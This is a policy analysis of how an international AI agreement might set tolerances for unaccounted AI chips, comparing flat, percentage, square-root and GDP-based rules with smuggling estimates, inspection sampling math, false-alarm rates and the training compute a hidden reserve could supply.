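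The inspectors' methods can also add an error proportional to the chip base. If they check 10,000 randomly chosen chips in each state and 0.1% of the stock is missing, random sampling alone gives their estimate of the missing chips a standard deviation of about 3,200 chips in State A and 30 in State C. They can reduce the error in State A by checking more chips there.

### What outsiders can trace

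With no agreement in force, there are no inspection results to show which kind of error dominates. The best public evidence comes from researchers' estimates based on sales figures, but the units need care. The 20.2 million "chips" in Koopmanschap and Barten's account of Epoch AI's data are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies about 20 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025. The 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten list for China also matches Epoch AI's statement that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's computing power.

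If an agreement set its tolerance as a number of chips, states could leave more computing power unaccounted for with every new generation, because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI estimates that the US company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e. A thousand missing chips from that quarter would be about 2,500 H100e.

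About 22% of the 20.2 million H100e has no named owner, but much of that belongs to Chinese and smaller companies that the database does not list separately, so 22% is not the share that inspectors would find unaccounted for. The database also records who owns a chip but not where it is, so a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is named.

The figures for named owners are also uncertain. They build on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which gives 90% intervals that mostly span a factor of about two and does not explicitly subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI also warns that the errors for different owners may be correlated. For example, if it has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated what several companies bought from Nvidia. Adding up more companies would not remove this shared bias.

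Even the choice between counting by owner and counting by location can change a national total substantially. Epoch AI's ownership data put China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, while its later work with customs records, listed in *Geopolitics of AI*, puts about 10% in China. The figures measure different things over different periods, so they need not agree. But on a world stock of 20 million H100e, five percentage points is a million H100e, a hundred times the 10,000 chips that State A is arguing about.

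### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Researchers have studied smuggling more than any other part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch AI reached these figures by estimating the same flow from both ends.

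The supply-side estimate starts with a dozen cases from indictments and press investigations in which someone had allegedly diverted chips or could not account for them. These cases total about 282,000 H100e. The estimate lowers that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators found about a quarter of all smuggling. The resulting median is about 530,000 H100e.

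At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for buyers who bypass the dealers, and got a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

This part of the model draws heavily on a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS described the data as patchy and likely unreliable.

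It is encouraging that the two results are close, but they are not fully independent. Some cases appear in both, and Epoch AI could not tell how much the servers in one large US indictment overlap with those that reporters saw on sale in China. Epoch AI's final range is also narrower than either original range because it averaged the two sets of simulations.

The least reliable number is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report's text gives a 90% range of 10 to 80%, but a note gives 10 to 60%. If investigators have found a tenth of the smuggled chips, the true total is several times higher than if they have found more than half, and Epoch AI says there isn't enough evidence to tell which is closer.

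Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged 282,000 H100e. The indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro covers about 141,000, and Megaspeed accounts for about 111,000, which is Epoch AI's conversion of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find. If Nvidia did later find those chips, the alleged total falls to about 171,000. Losses this concentrated don't follow either growth formula, because one dishonest buyer can make a count wrong by 100,000 H100e in a state of any size.

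Evidence published since April points to large flows but does not narrow the estimate much. Epoch AI's trade analysis found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as differences in how countries classify goods or record their origin. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, searched shipment-level trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Prosecutors valued the servers in the Supermicro case at $2.5 billion, so searching for documents that name the chips seems to catch very little. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

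### Gaming and workstation cards

All these figures leave out many processors that can run AI software, such as gaming cards in home computers and the professional cards that businesses buy for design and film effects. Epoch AI's sales data cover only dedicated AI accelerators, and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics processors. Neither source estimates how many gaming and professional cards each country has.

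The combined capacity of gaming cards in H100e is the number of cards multiplied by the speed of each relative to an H100. In an invented example, people in State B own 10 million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100. The total is 1 million H100e, as much as State B's entire declared stock. If each card were only a twentieth as fast as an H100, the total would still be 500,000 H100e. State B's government could use less than these totals suggest, because the cards are in millions of homes, and links between homes are far slower than those inside a data centre.

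The case for counting consumer cards is that a state that could not buy more accelerators could exploit an exemption by filling a warehouse with gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect more of the work to become possible on consumer cards in scattered places as hardware improves and training methods need less communication between chips, so excluding these cards may become less safe over time.

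However, nobody could count gaming cards accurately. If State B could account for 90% of its cards, the remaining 10% would be a gap of 100,000 H100e, compared with 1,000 H100e if 0.1% of its accelerators were unaccounted for. An alarm level high enough to allow for the larger gap would also hide many missing accelerators. Counting the cards would double State B's declared stock, so a percentage tolerance would double too, even though State B had no more accelerators than before. And inspectors would have to check for cards in people's homes, which few parliaments would accept.

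A better rule would depend on where the cards are. MIRI's draft treaty already applies to groups of chips above 16 H100e, or 160 of State B's gaming cards. That is far more than a household owns, but a visual effects studio or a university might have that many in one building. Professional cards in company servers could go on the register because businesses keep invoices and asset lists for them. Cards in homes would stay outside both the declared stock and the tolerance, and inspectors would watch for bulk purchases instead.

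### Economy, chip base or export controls?

The size of a state's economy poorly predicts even how many chips it has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in a worldwide dataset and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries, including Germany and Japan. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of where AI computing power has ended up since 2022 is similar, with 72% in the United States and about 10% in China. China's economy is more than half the size of America's, but by Epoch AI's estimate China has about a seventh as much AI computing power.

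The chip base ought to be a better predictor, since more chips mean more records to get wrong, but the largest gap anyone has estimated is in China, which has fewer chips than the United States. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100e, nearly 60% of the 1.12 million it attributes to Chinese owners. If the United States has about 72% of a world stock of 20 million, it would have to lose track of 4.6% of its chips to have a gap that large. That seems unlikely when so few companies own most of them, although nobody has searched for missing chips in America as hard as journalists and prosecutors have searched for smuggled ones in China.

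Export controls best explain the known cases. The chips go missing on the way to a country that cannot buy them legally, often in smaller economies along the route. Grunewald notes that one Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion, which would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred. Singapore has brought charges over 917 servers that two companies bought in 41 transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysian officials had spent months investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary without establishing whether it had re-exported any hardware, though the prime minister said there was no evidence that it had.

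The US government seems to read the evidence the same way. The rule it issued in November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US (ChinaTalk, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*). None of the five countries is among the largest owners of chips.

The cases are too few for a statistical test, and they are not a fair sample because investigators look for missing chips where export controls give them a reason to. The pattern could also change under an agreement. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise in smuggling between 2024 and 2025 to changes in US export controls that made smuggling more rewarding. If an agreement let Chinese companies buy chips openly and register them, much of that incentive would disappear. Governments and companies that wanted more computing power than the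 agreement allowed would then have the strongest reason to hide chips, and some of them might be in State A.

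## How many unaccounted chips would each scaling rule allow?

Counting errors may justify a higher alarm level for State A, but the permitted amount needs a separate rule. Negotiators could choose from at least four. In the comparison below, each rule allows State B 1,000 unaccounted H100e. States A, B and C have declared 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 H100e, as before, and have gross domestic products (GDP) of $30 trillion, $20 trillion and $2 trillion. All these figures are invented.

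| Rule | Formula | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | The same number for every state | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Percentage | 0.1% of declared stock | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Square root | Square root of declared stock in H100e | 3,162 | 1,000 | 316 |
| GDP | 50 H100e per trillion dollars of GDP | 1,500 | 1,000 | 100 |

Under the flat rule, State C may have one chip in a hundred unaccounted for, and State A only one in ten thousand. The percentage rule allows each state one in a thousand, which is ten times more chips for State A and a tenth as many for State C. The square-root rule falls between the two, and its allowance grows at the same rate as the total error from independent counting mistakes.

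State A has ten times as many chips as State B, but the GDP rule gives it an allowance only 1.5 times as large, so its negotiators would do better to argue from the size of its chip stock than from the size of its economy. State C gets 100 H100e under either the GDP rule or the percentage rule, because its economy and its chip stock are both a tenth of State B's.

### The economy and the chip base favour different states

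The United States and China roughly resemble States A and B. For 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts a GDP of $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China at market exchange rates, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). At purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in prices, China's GDP is $44.6 trillion, about 37% larger than America's, according to VnEconomy's *20 nền kinh tế lớn nhất thế giới theo hai cách tính*, a Vietnamese article on the same IMF forecasts.

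Their chip bases are much further apart, whether Epoch AI estimates them by location or by owner. The last column of the table shows how many H100e the United States could have unaccounted for under a proportional rule that allowed China 1,000.

| Measure of size | United States | China | US permitted amount (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at PPP | about $32.6 trillion | $44.6 trillion | about 730 |
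| GDP at market rates | $32.64 trillion | $21.55 trillion | about 1,500 |
| AI compute by location | 72% of world total | about 10% | about 7,200 |
| AI compute by owner | at least 71% | just over 5% | about 13,000 or more |

American negotiators would therefore want a rule based on chips, and Chinese negotiators would want one based on GDP, preferably at PPP. The difference is also growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts the US share of new computing power at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and at 78% in the first half of 2026.

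Neither market-rate GDP nor PPP GDP is clearly the right measure. States buy foreign chips at market prices, which is a reason to use market rates, but PPP better reflects what they pay for electricity and construction at home. The choice would matter to many other countries. Germany's economy is larger than India's at market rates, but India's is nearly three times as large at PPP. Switching to PPP also moves Indonesia from 17th place to seventh. Indonesia is one of the five countries under the new US licence requirement, so a PPP rule would allow more unaccounted chips in a country where the US government already expects chips to go missing.

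Either GDP rule would give Europe a large allowance relative to its computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the data behind a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the continent has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute and about 25% of world GDP. The United States has a similar share of world GDP at market rates, so a GDP rule would allow the two about the same number of unaccounted chips, even though the United States has more than ten times as much computing power.

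A rule based on chips also needs a unit of measurement. Europe 2031 notes that China's share of the world's AI compute is about 5% measured in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. According to Banyan Hill, China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% by computing power. If the parties divided a world total by electrical power or by number of chips, China's share would be about twice what it would be in H100e.

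### Whose chips are they?

Before a state can claim 0.1% of its stock, the parties have to agree which chips belong to it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between activities linked to firms headquartered in a country and activities on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of them is on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection by itself establishes government control.

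Oracle's data centre at Batam in Indonesia has an American owner, and ChinaTalk considers its tenants likely to be Chinese. Unless the treaty specified which state should count the site's chips, all three states might include them in their declared stock. If the site held 100,000 H100e, a 0.1% rule would allow 100 H100e to go unaccounted for, and each of the three governments could claim that allowance.

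The US export rule of November 2026 is based on who uses the chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that gives substantial computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is based in China, and it counts linked data centres together, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates from its own model that about a fifth of China's compute is rented abroad. If so, counting by user would make China's stock about a quarter larger than counting only the chips in China.

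That would be awkward for a chip register because users change quickly. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. If those chips had been on China's register, the cancellation would have cut the country's declared stock by 100,000 even though no chips had moved.

Location is easier to check, since inspectors visit buildings and the host government can let them in. But using it to set allowances would give some countries an allowance based on other people's chips. According to ChinaTalk's count from Epoch AI data, sites with probably Chinese tenants in Batam, Indonesia, and Johor, Malaysia, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. A 0.1% rule would have raised the two countries' combined allowance by about 700 H100e over that period, with most of the increase probably going to Malaysia.

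### What each measure rewards

A percentage rule raises a state's permitted amount by one H100e for every 1,000 it declares. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, those 1,000 would cost about $31 million. A government would buy them to train and run AI models, not to raise its permitted amount, which would grow as a side effect.

Declaring chips that did not exist would not work either. If State C declared 10,000 of them, its permitted amount would rise by 10 H100e, but inspectors would be unable to find 10,000 chips. Storing obsolete chips instead of destroying them would work better. A state that stored 1 million H100e of them would keep 1,000 H100e of permitted amount, and inspectors would find every chip where the register listed it.

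The percentage rule also gives states some incentive to declare their chips. If State C declared 10,000 previously unreported chips, its unaccounted stock would fall by 10,000 chips and its permitted amount would rise by 10. A state that kept its data centres secret would have a smaller declared stock, and so a smaller permitted amount. This could matter for China, where outsiders see only part of the stock. In a chart based on Epoch AI's data, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

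The main attraction of a GDP rule is that a state cannot raise its allowance by buying or hoarding chips. Governments compile their own GDP figures, but exaggerating them would add few chips to the allowance. India recently revised its method, and a former finance secretary accused the government of artificially boosting growth, according to Business Today's *India to overtake Japan as world’s fourth largest economy in 2027*. The government's chief economic adviser rejected the charge, and the IMF welcomed the new method. The IMF forecasts that India's GDP will be $4.52 trillion in 2027, according to Financial Express' *India to overtake Japan as 4th-largest economy in 2027*. At 50 H100e per trillion dollars, India would be allowed 226 H100e, and exaggerating its GDP by 5% would add 11.

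Changes in exchange rates are a bigger problem. If State B's currency lost 10% against the dollar, its GDP in dollars would fall from $20 trillion to $18 trillion, and its permitted amount would fall from 1,000 H100e to 900. If State B had 950 H100e unaccounted for, it would then breach the agreement only because its currency had fallen. The parties could prevent most of this problem by averaging GDP over several years.

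The weak link between GDP and chips would be harder to fix. A country with State B's economy and only 5,000 H100e would still be allowed to lose 1,000, a fifth of its declared stock. A country with a small economy could host a huge foreign data centre and have almost no room for ordinary mistakes in its records. If the permitted amount depends on what somebody could do with the missing chips, losing 1,000 is no more acceptable in the first country than in the second.

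The flat rule favours groups of states that join separately. If the European Union's 27 members each joined the agreement, they could have a total of 27,000 H100e unaccounted for, while the United States could have 1,000. If the Union joined as a single party, its limit would also be 1,000. The square-root rule has a milder version of the same problem, because four equal states would together be allowed twice as much as one state with their combined stock. Under the percentage rule, grouping makes no difference.

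### The world total, now and in three years

The flat rule looks strictest for State A but loosest in its worldwide total. If about 190 states joined the agreement and each were allowed 1,000 H100e, the total would be 190,000, compared with only 20,000 for 0.1% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e.

The world would be unlikely to reach the ceiling of 190,000. Many states have far fewer than 1,000 accelerators, though a state with no registered chips could still have unreported ones. Rival governments would not pool their unaccounted chips, but a company with subsidiaries in 20 countries could hide 1,000 H100e in each without any state exceeding its limit. To bring the flat rule's total down to 20,000, the parties would have to cut the permitted amount to about 105 H100e per state, which for State A would be about one chip in 95,000.

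The total under the square-root rule depends on how the chips are distributed. Suppose the United States has 14.4 million H100e and China 2 million, in line with Epoch AI's estimate by location. If the other 188 states shared the remaining 3.6 million equally, the rule would allow about 31,000 unaccounted H100e worldwide. If only 20 of them shared it equally, the total would be about 14,000. The GDP rule allows the fewest, about 6,400 H100e for a world economy of $128 trillion, but only because the comparison is based on State B, which has a large economy for its chip stock.

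These totals would change quickly. The computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to a Russian trade report on Epoch AI's figures, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a higher average since 2022, 3.3-fold a year. The next table assumes that every state's stock grows 2.6-fold a year for three years and that GDP grows about 4.6% a year in dollars, the average rate implied by the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

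| Rule | World total now (H100e) | World total after three years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| Percentage | 20,000 | about 352,000 |
| Square root | 14,000 to 31,000 | 57,000 to 131,000 |
| GDP | 6,400 | about 7,300 |

Under the percentage rule, State A's permitted amount would rise from 10,000 H100e to about 176,000. Even State C's would reach about 1,760, which is more than the flat rule allows any state. These increases would happen without a vote. Because the percentage would still be 0.1%, the parties might believe the agreement was as strict as when they signed it.

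Growth may well be slower than that. Europe 2031 expects bottlenecks in chip production to reduce it from about 2.2-fold a year today, measured in gigawatts, to 1.25-fold by 2031. The world's AI computing capacity would still rise from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. A fixed percentage would then allow about twelve times as much unaccounted compute in gigawatts, and more in H100e if newer chips do more work per watt. An agreement that capped chip production would slow growth further, and might be the only way to make a fixed percentage safe to keep.

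A flat limit in H100e would not be perfectly stable either, because a thousand H100e of new chips can run more AI agents than a thousand H100e of old ones. The unit measures how many calculations a chip can do, but running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when total computing power grew 2.6-fold.

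This drift is much smaller than the growth in the total allowed under the percentage rule, which would overtake the flat rule's world total once the world stock reached 190 million H100e. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, that would take about two years and four months. Negotiators who had rejected the flat rule because 190,000 was too many would then have to justify a rule that allowed just as many, with the total still growing.

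## What does a fixed tolerance cost to verify in a large economy?

State A's negotiators have a practical argument for scaling the tolerance that does not depend on how anyone measures an economy. If every state may have 1,000 chips unaccounted for, inspectors must look for 1,000 missing chips among 10 million in State A but only 100,000 in State C. They need more checks in State A, and if they compare totals, they will wrongly accuse it far more often. The calculations below use invented figures and treat every chip as one H100e.

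### Looking for missing chips in a sample

Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips on a register instead of all of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, they need about this many checks:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/M))

N is the number of chips on the register and M is the number missing. The formula comes from the chance that the sample includes none of the missing chips. If inspectors check 0.3% of State A's chips, each missing chip has a 99.7% chance of not being picked. The chance that none of 1,000 missing chips is picked is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%.

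| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the register | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Checks needed if 1,000 are missing | 29,900 | 2,990 | 299 |
| Checks needed if 0.1% are missing | about 3,000 | about 3,000 | about 3,000 |

With a fixed limit of 1,000 unaccounted chips, inspectors check 0.3% of the chips in each state, so State A needs a hundred times as many checks as State C. With a limit of 0.1% of a state's chips, they make the same number of checks in both states, which covers 3% of State C's chips but only 0.03% of State A's.

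A fixed tolerance also means more work for nuclear inspectors at larger plants. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) applies this formula to plants that make uranium fuel. At a plant of any size, a thief would have to replace 862 fuel rods with dummies to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors would need to test 237 rods a year at a plant processing 200 tons of uranium and 711 at one processing 600 tons. Their total work, including auditing the records, would rise from 47 to 134 person-days a year. The legal maximums for plants of those sizes were 172 and 316 person-days.

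The only published figure for chips is rough. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumed that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners sent the chips to a central site. At that rate, State A would need 30 inspectors, State B three, and State C one inspector for less than four months. Repeating the checks every quarter would take about 120 inspectors in State A, compared with the 280 the IAEA had for the whole world in 2021. Shavit's inspectors also examine a log of each chip's activity and look for tampering, so checking only that a chip is present might be quicker.

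The formula gives too small a sample when an agreement tolerates some missing chips, because finding one missing chip does not prove that the state has exceeded its limit. If State A had lost only 500 chips, a sample of 29,900 would still include at least one of them 78% of the time. To tell 500 missing chips from 1,000, with a 5% chance of error either way, inspectors would need about 310,000 checks in State A and 3,100 in State C. At Shavit's rate, State A alone would need more inspectors than the IAEA had.

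### How an honest state sets off the alarm

False alarms are a bigger problem when inspectors compare a state's total stock with the total in its books. Suppose the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of 0.1% of the declared stock in every state, as it would if a shared bias of that size affected the records.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
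| False alarms at an alarm level of 1,000 | 46% of counts | 16% of counts | almost never |
| Alarm level that limits false alarms to 5% | 16,450 | 1,645 | 165 |
| Diversion that inspectors would detect 95% of the time | 32,900 | 3,290 | 329 |

An honest State A would exceed a flat alarm level of 1,000 chips in nearly half of all counts. If 1,000 chips really were missing, the alarm would go off 50% of the time, which is only slightly more often, so it would be almost useless as evidence. With four counts a year and errors that are independent from one count to the next, an honest State A would have a better than 90% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

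Inspectors could limit State A's false alarms to 5% by raising its alarm level to 16,450 chips. But they would then have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if it involved at least about 32,900 chips, which is 3.29 standard deviations, the same multiple used in nuclear accounting. That is more than three times the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues' proposal would license. A diversion of 1,000 chips would set off the alarm only 6% of the time.

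Even an alarm level of 16,450 is too low for State A if the parties want to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% a year rather than 5% per count. Reardon and colleagues corrected for this at plants with two inventories a year by allowing a false alarm rate of about 2.5% at each inventory. With four counts a year, the rate would have to be about 1.3% per count, which would raise State A's alarm level to about 22,300.

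The results for fuel plants support State A's complaint. With the measurement methods of the time, inspectors using the accounts had a 90.5% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity at the 200-ton plant, but only a 26.5% chance at the 600-ton plant. Measurement errors grew with the size of the plant, while the significant quantity stayed the same.

Each false alarm costs money to resolve. Baker and colleagues write that after an ambiguous finding, inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate a particular company or site, and then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, they could require a state to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. At the paper's assumed rate of $2 an hour for an H100, switching off all of State A's chips would idle $480 million of computing a day. Few false alarms would lead to a full shutdown, but with quarterly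 counts and a flat alarm level of 1,000, State A would have to respond to about two false alarms a year.

Governments might learn to ignore these alarms and then dismiss a real diversion as one more mistake. Opponents of the agreement might instead cite every alarm as proof that nobody can verify it. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

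Daley expects a similar dispute over AI to be self-reinforcing. Doubt about compliance leads to demands for more access, which raise fears of spying. Those fears lead the state to restrict access, which creates more doubt. False alarms in State A would give both sides new arguments about twice a year.

### What a large state can buy

One objection is that State A can afford more inspectors. Its 10 million H100e would have cost about $310 billion at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure), the 30 inspectors for the basic sample would cost $9 million a year. The 310 for the larger sample would cost $93 million a year, about 0.03% of the cost of the chips.

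Inspectors may have to visit many of the chips anyway to check how their owners use them. Shavit estimated that catching a forbidden training run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 checks a year across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is nearly eight times the 29,900 checks State A needs for missing chips. Each check includes reading the chip's serial number, so it would also show that the chip is still there.

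Enforcing a lower training limit would take more work. Based on Shavit's figures, enforcing the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would take about 770,000 checks a year for 10 million chips as fast as an H100, compared with about 7,700 for State C's 100,000 chips. Compared with that workload, the effort of looking for missing chips is a weak reason to give State A a larger tolerance.

Making the records accurate enough would be harder than paying for inspections. For inspectors to detect a loss of 1,000 chips 95% of the time, with false alarms in 5% of counts, the standard deviation of State A's total would have to fall from 10,000 to about 304, or 0.003% of its stock. If one record in a hundred is wrong, State A would narrowly miss this target even with no shared errors, because independent errors would give a standard deviation of 315. State A would have to make fewer individual mistakes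 and also remove almost every error that its records share.

State A might also overestimate the accuracy of its records. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (2017), by Bonner, Burr and colleagues at the IAEA and a German research centre, discusses "dark uncertainty", the error that people did not predict in their calculations but find when they compare real measurements. If inspectors set State A's alarm level assuming a standard deviation of 0.05% of the stock, and it was really 0.1%, false alarms would occur in 21% of counts instead of 5%.

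Inspectors can deal with false alarms better by tracing individual chips than by perfecting the total count. Nobody can tell which gram of plutonium is missing from a plant, but every registered chip has a serial number and a last known owner. Suppose technicians in State A scrapped 10,000 chips without getting certificates. The total would be 10,000 short, ten times the limit, but a sample of 29,900 chips would include only about 30 of the scrapped ones. If State A can prove what happened to those 30, and no other chip in the sample is missing, inspectors can be 95% confident that it has diverted fewer than about 1,000.

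This works only if State A can produce the proof. A chip shredded without paperwork leaves little evidence, and a government that had diverted chips could forge disposal records. State A would therefore benefit more from spending money on certifying destruction than on reconciling its totals.

Inspections would also reveal some of State A's secrets. Some of the sampled chips would be in military or intelligence data centres, and repeated visits could reveal how much computing power the state has for such work. Shavit suggests moving the sampled chips to a neutral site after removing any storage that holds sensitive data. That would protect the data, but inspectors would still learn how many chips each facility has.

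### Chips that were never on the list

Sampling can reveal that listed chips are missing, but it cannot detect chips that nobody reported. Shavit therefore combines sampling with supply-chain monitoring, so that inspectors know who owns which chips. He warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate some of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold.

To detect any unlisted chips inside declared data centres, Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the electricity each site uses with the amount its declared chips should need. At about one kilowatt per chip, a site with 50,000 declared chips draws 50 megawatts, and a 1% error could hide 500 unlisted chips. If State A had 200 such sites and State C had two, the same error could hide 100,000 chips in State A and 1,000 in State C. With this method, at least, the number of chips that could go undetected grows with the number declared.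 Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of all AI computing could fall within verification's margin of error, especially when inspectors rely on physical sensors.

Inspectors looking for chips outside declared sites can start with production records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced worldwide, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They think a facility with 100,000 H100e would be hard to hide, but they don't rule one out. Production records also can't show which country the untraced chips are in, so somebody has to search for them.

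The work then depends on how many buildings could hold the chips. Suppose each state has 2,000 buildings per trillion dollars of GDP with enough power for 1,000 chips. State A has 60,000 of these buildings and State C has 4,000. If one building in each state hides the chips, inspectors must visit 95% of the buildings to have a 95% chance of finding them, according to the sampling formula with M = 1. That would be 57,000 visits in State A and 3,800 in State C.

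Inspectors would not search at random on that scale, so they would need leads. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, monitoring of electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and special inspections. Baker and colleagues point out that builders, maintenance workers, equipment suppliers and finance staff may know about an undeclared data centre. But they doubt that whistleblower programmes would work against a government that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

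Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspectors must look for small sites as well as large ones, which is harder because many more buildings can hold 100 chips than 1,000.

The size of a state's economy affects verification most through the number of places where chips could be hidden, which depends more on the state's buildings and power grid than on its declared chips. A rich state that declared no chips would need no sampling, but searching it for hidden chips could take years.

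Even with a tolerance of 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to search small buildings, because a government hiding more than that could spread them over many such sites. State A's negotiators could argue otherwise, saying the tolerance would let inspectors ignore small buildings and concentrate on those with at least 10 megawatts of power, which are fewer and easier to spot.

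## What could a state do with a larger hidden reserve?

A tolerance of 10,000 chips might make State A easier to inspect, but other governments would want to know what State A could do with that many chips. Some chips may be unaccounted for only because of paperwork errors, but others could form a hidden reserve, which a state deliberately keeps for work that the agreement forbids. The draft agreements are mainly meant to prevent the training of very large AI models, and anyone can estimate how much training a given reserve allows.

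### From chips to training runs

The calculation needs four numbers:

training compute = number of H100e × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's full speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. With a full speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 40%, one H100e performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days.

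A thousand H100e would perform 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's training took. The 10,000 that the percentage rule allows State A would perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is between Epoch AI's figures for training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a rough estimate) and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP).

Inspectors comparing totals would detect a loss of 32,900 H100e in State A 95% of the time. With that much hardware, a government could reach 10^26 FLOP, about one and a half times the estimate for GPT-5 cited by Rahman (2026) in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about 160,000 H100e for 90 days. Newer models may have used more compute.

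Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that better data and algorithms often produce a more capable model with less computation. Negotiators use it anyway because they can limit compute before anyone trains a model, while nobody can reliably test a model's abilities until it exists.

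Whether a reserve is dangerous depends on the limit a state could break with it. Over 90 days, about 325 H100e are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Reaching 10^25 takes about 3,250, and reaching 10^27, the highest limit in the published proposals, takes about 325,000. The table shows how long reserves of different sizes would need.

| Hidden reserve (H100e) | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
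|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 32,900 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 21 hours | 9 days | 2.4 years |

If the limit is 10^24, the flat rule's 1,000 H100e is too much for any state, because even State C could use it to break the ban in a month. With the 316 H100e that the square-root rule allows it, State C would need about three months. If the limit is 10^27, State A would need eight years to break it with 10,000 H100e, so the parties could accept a much larger tolerance.

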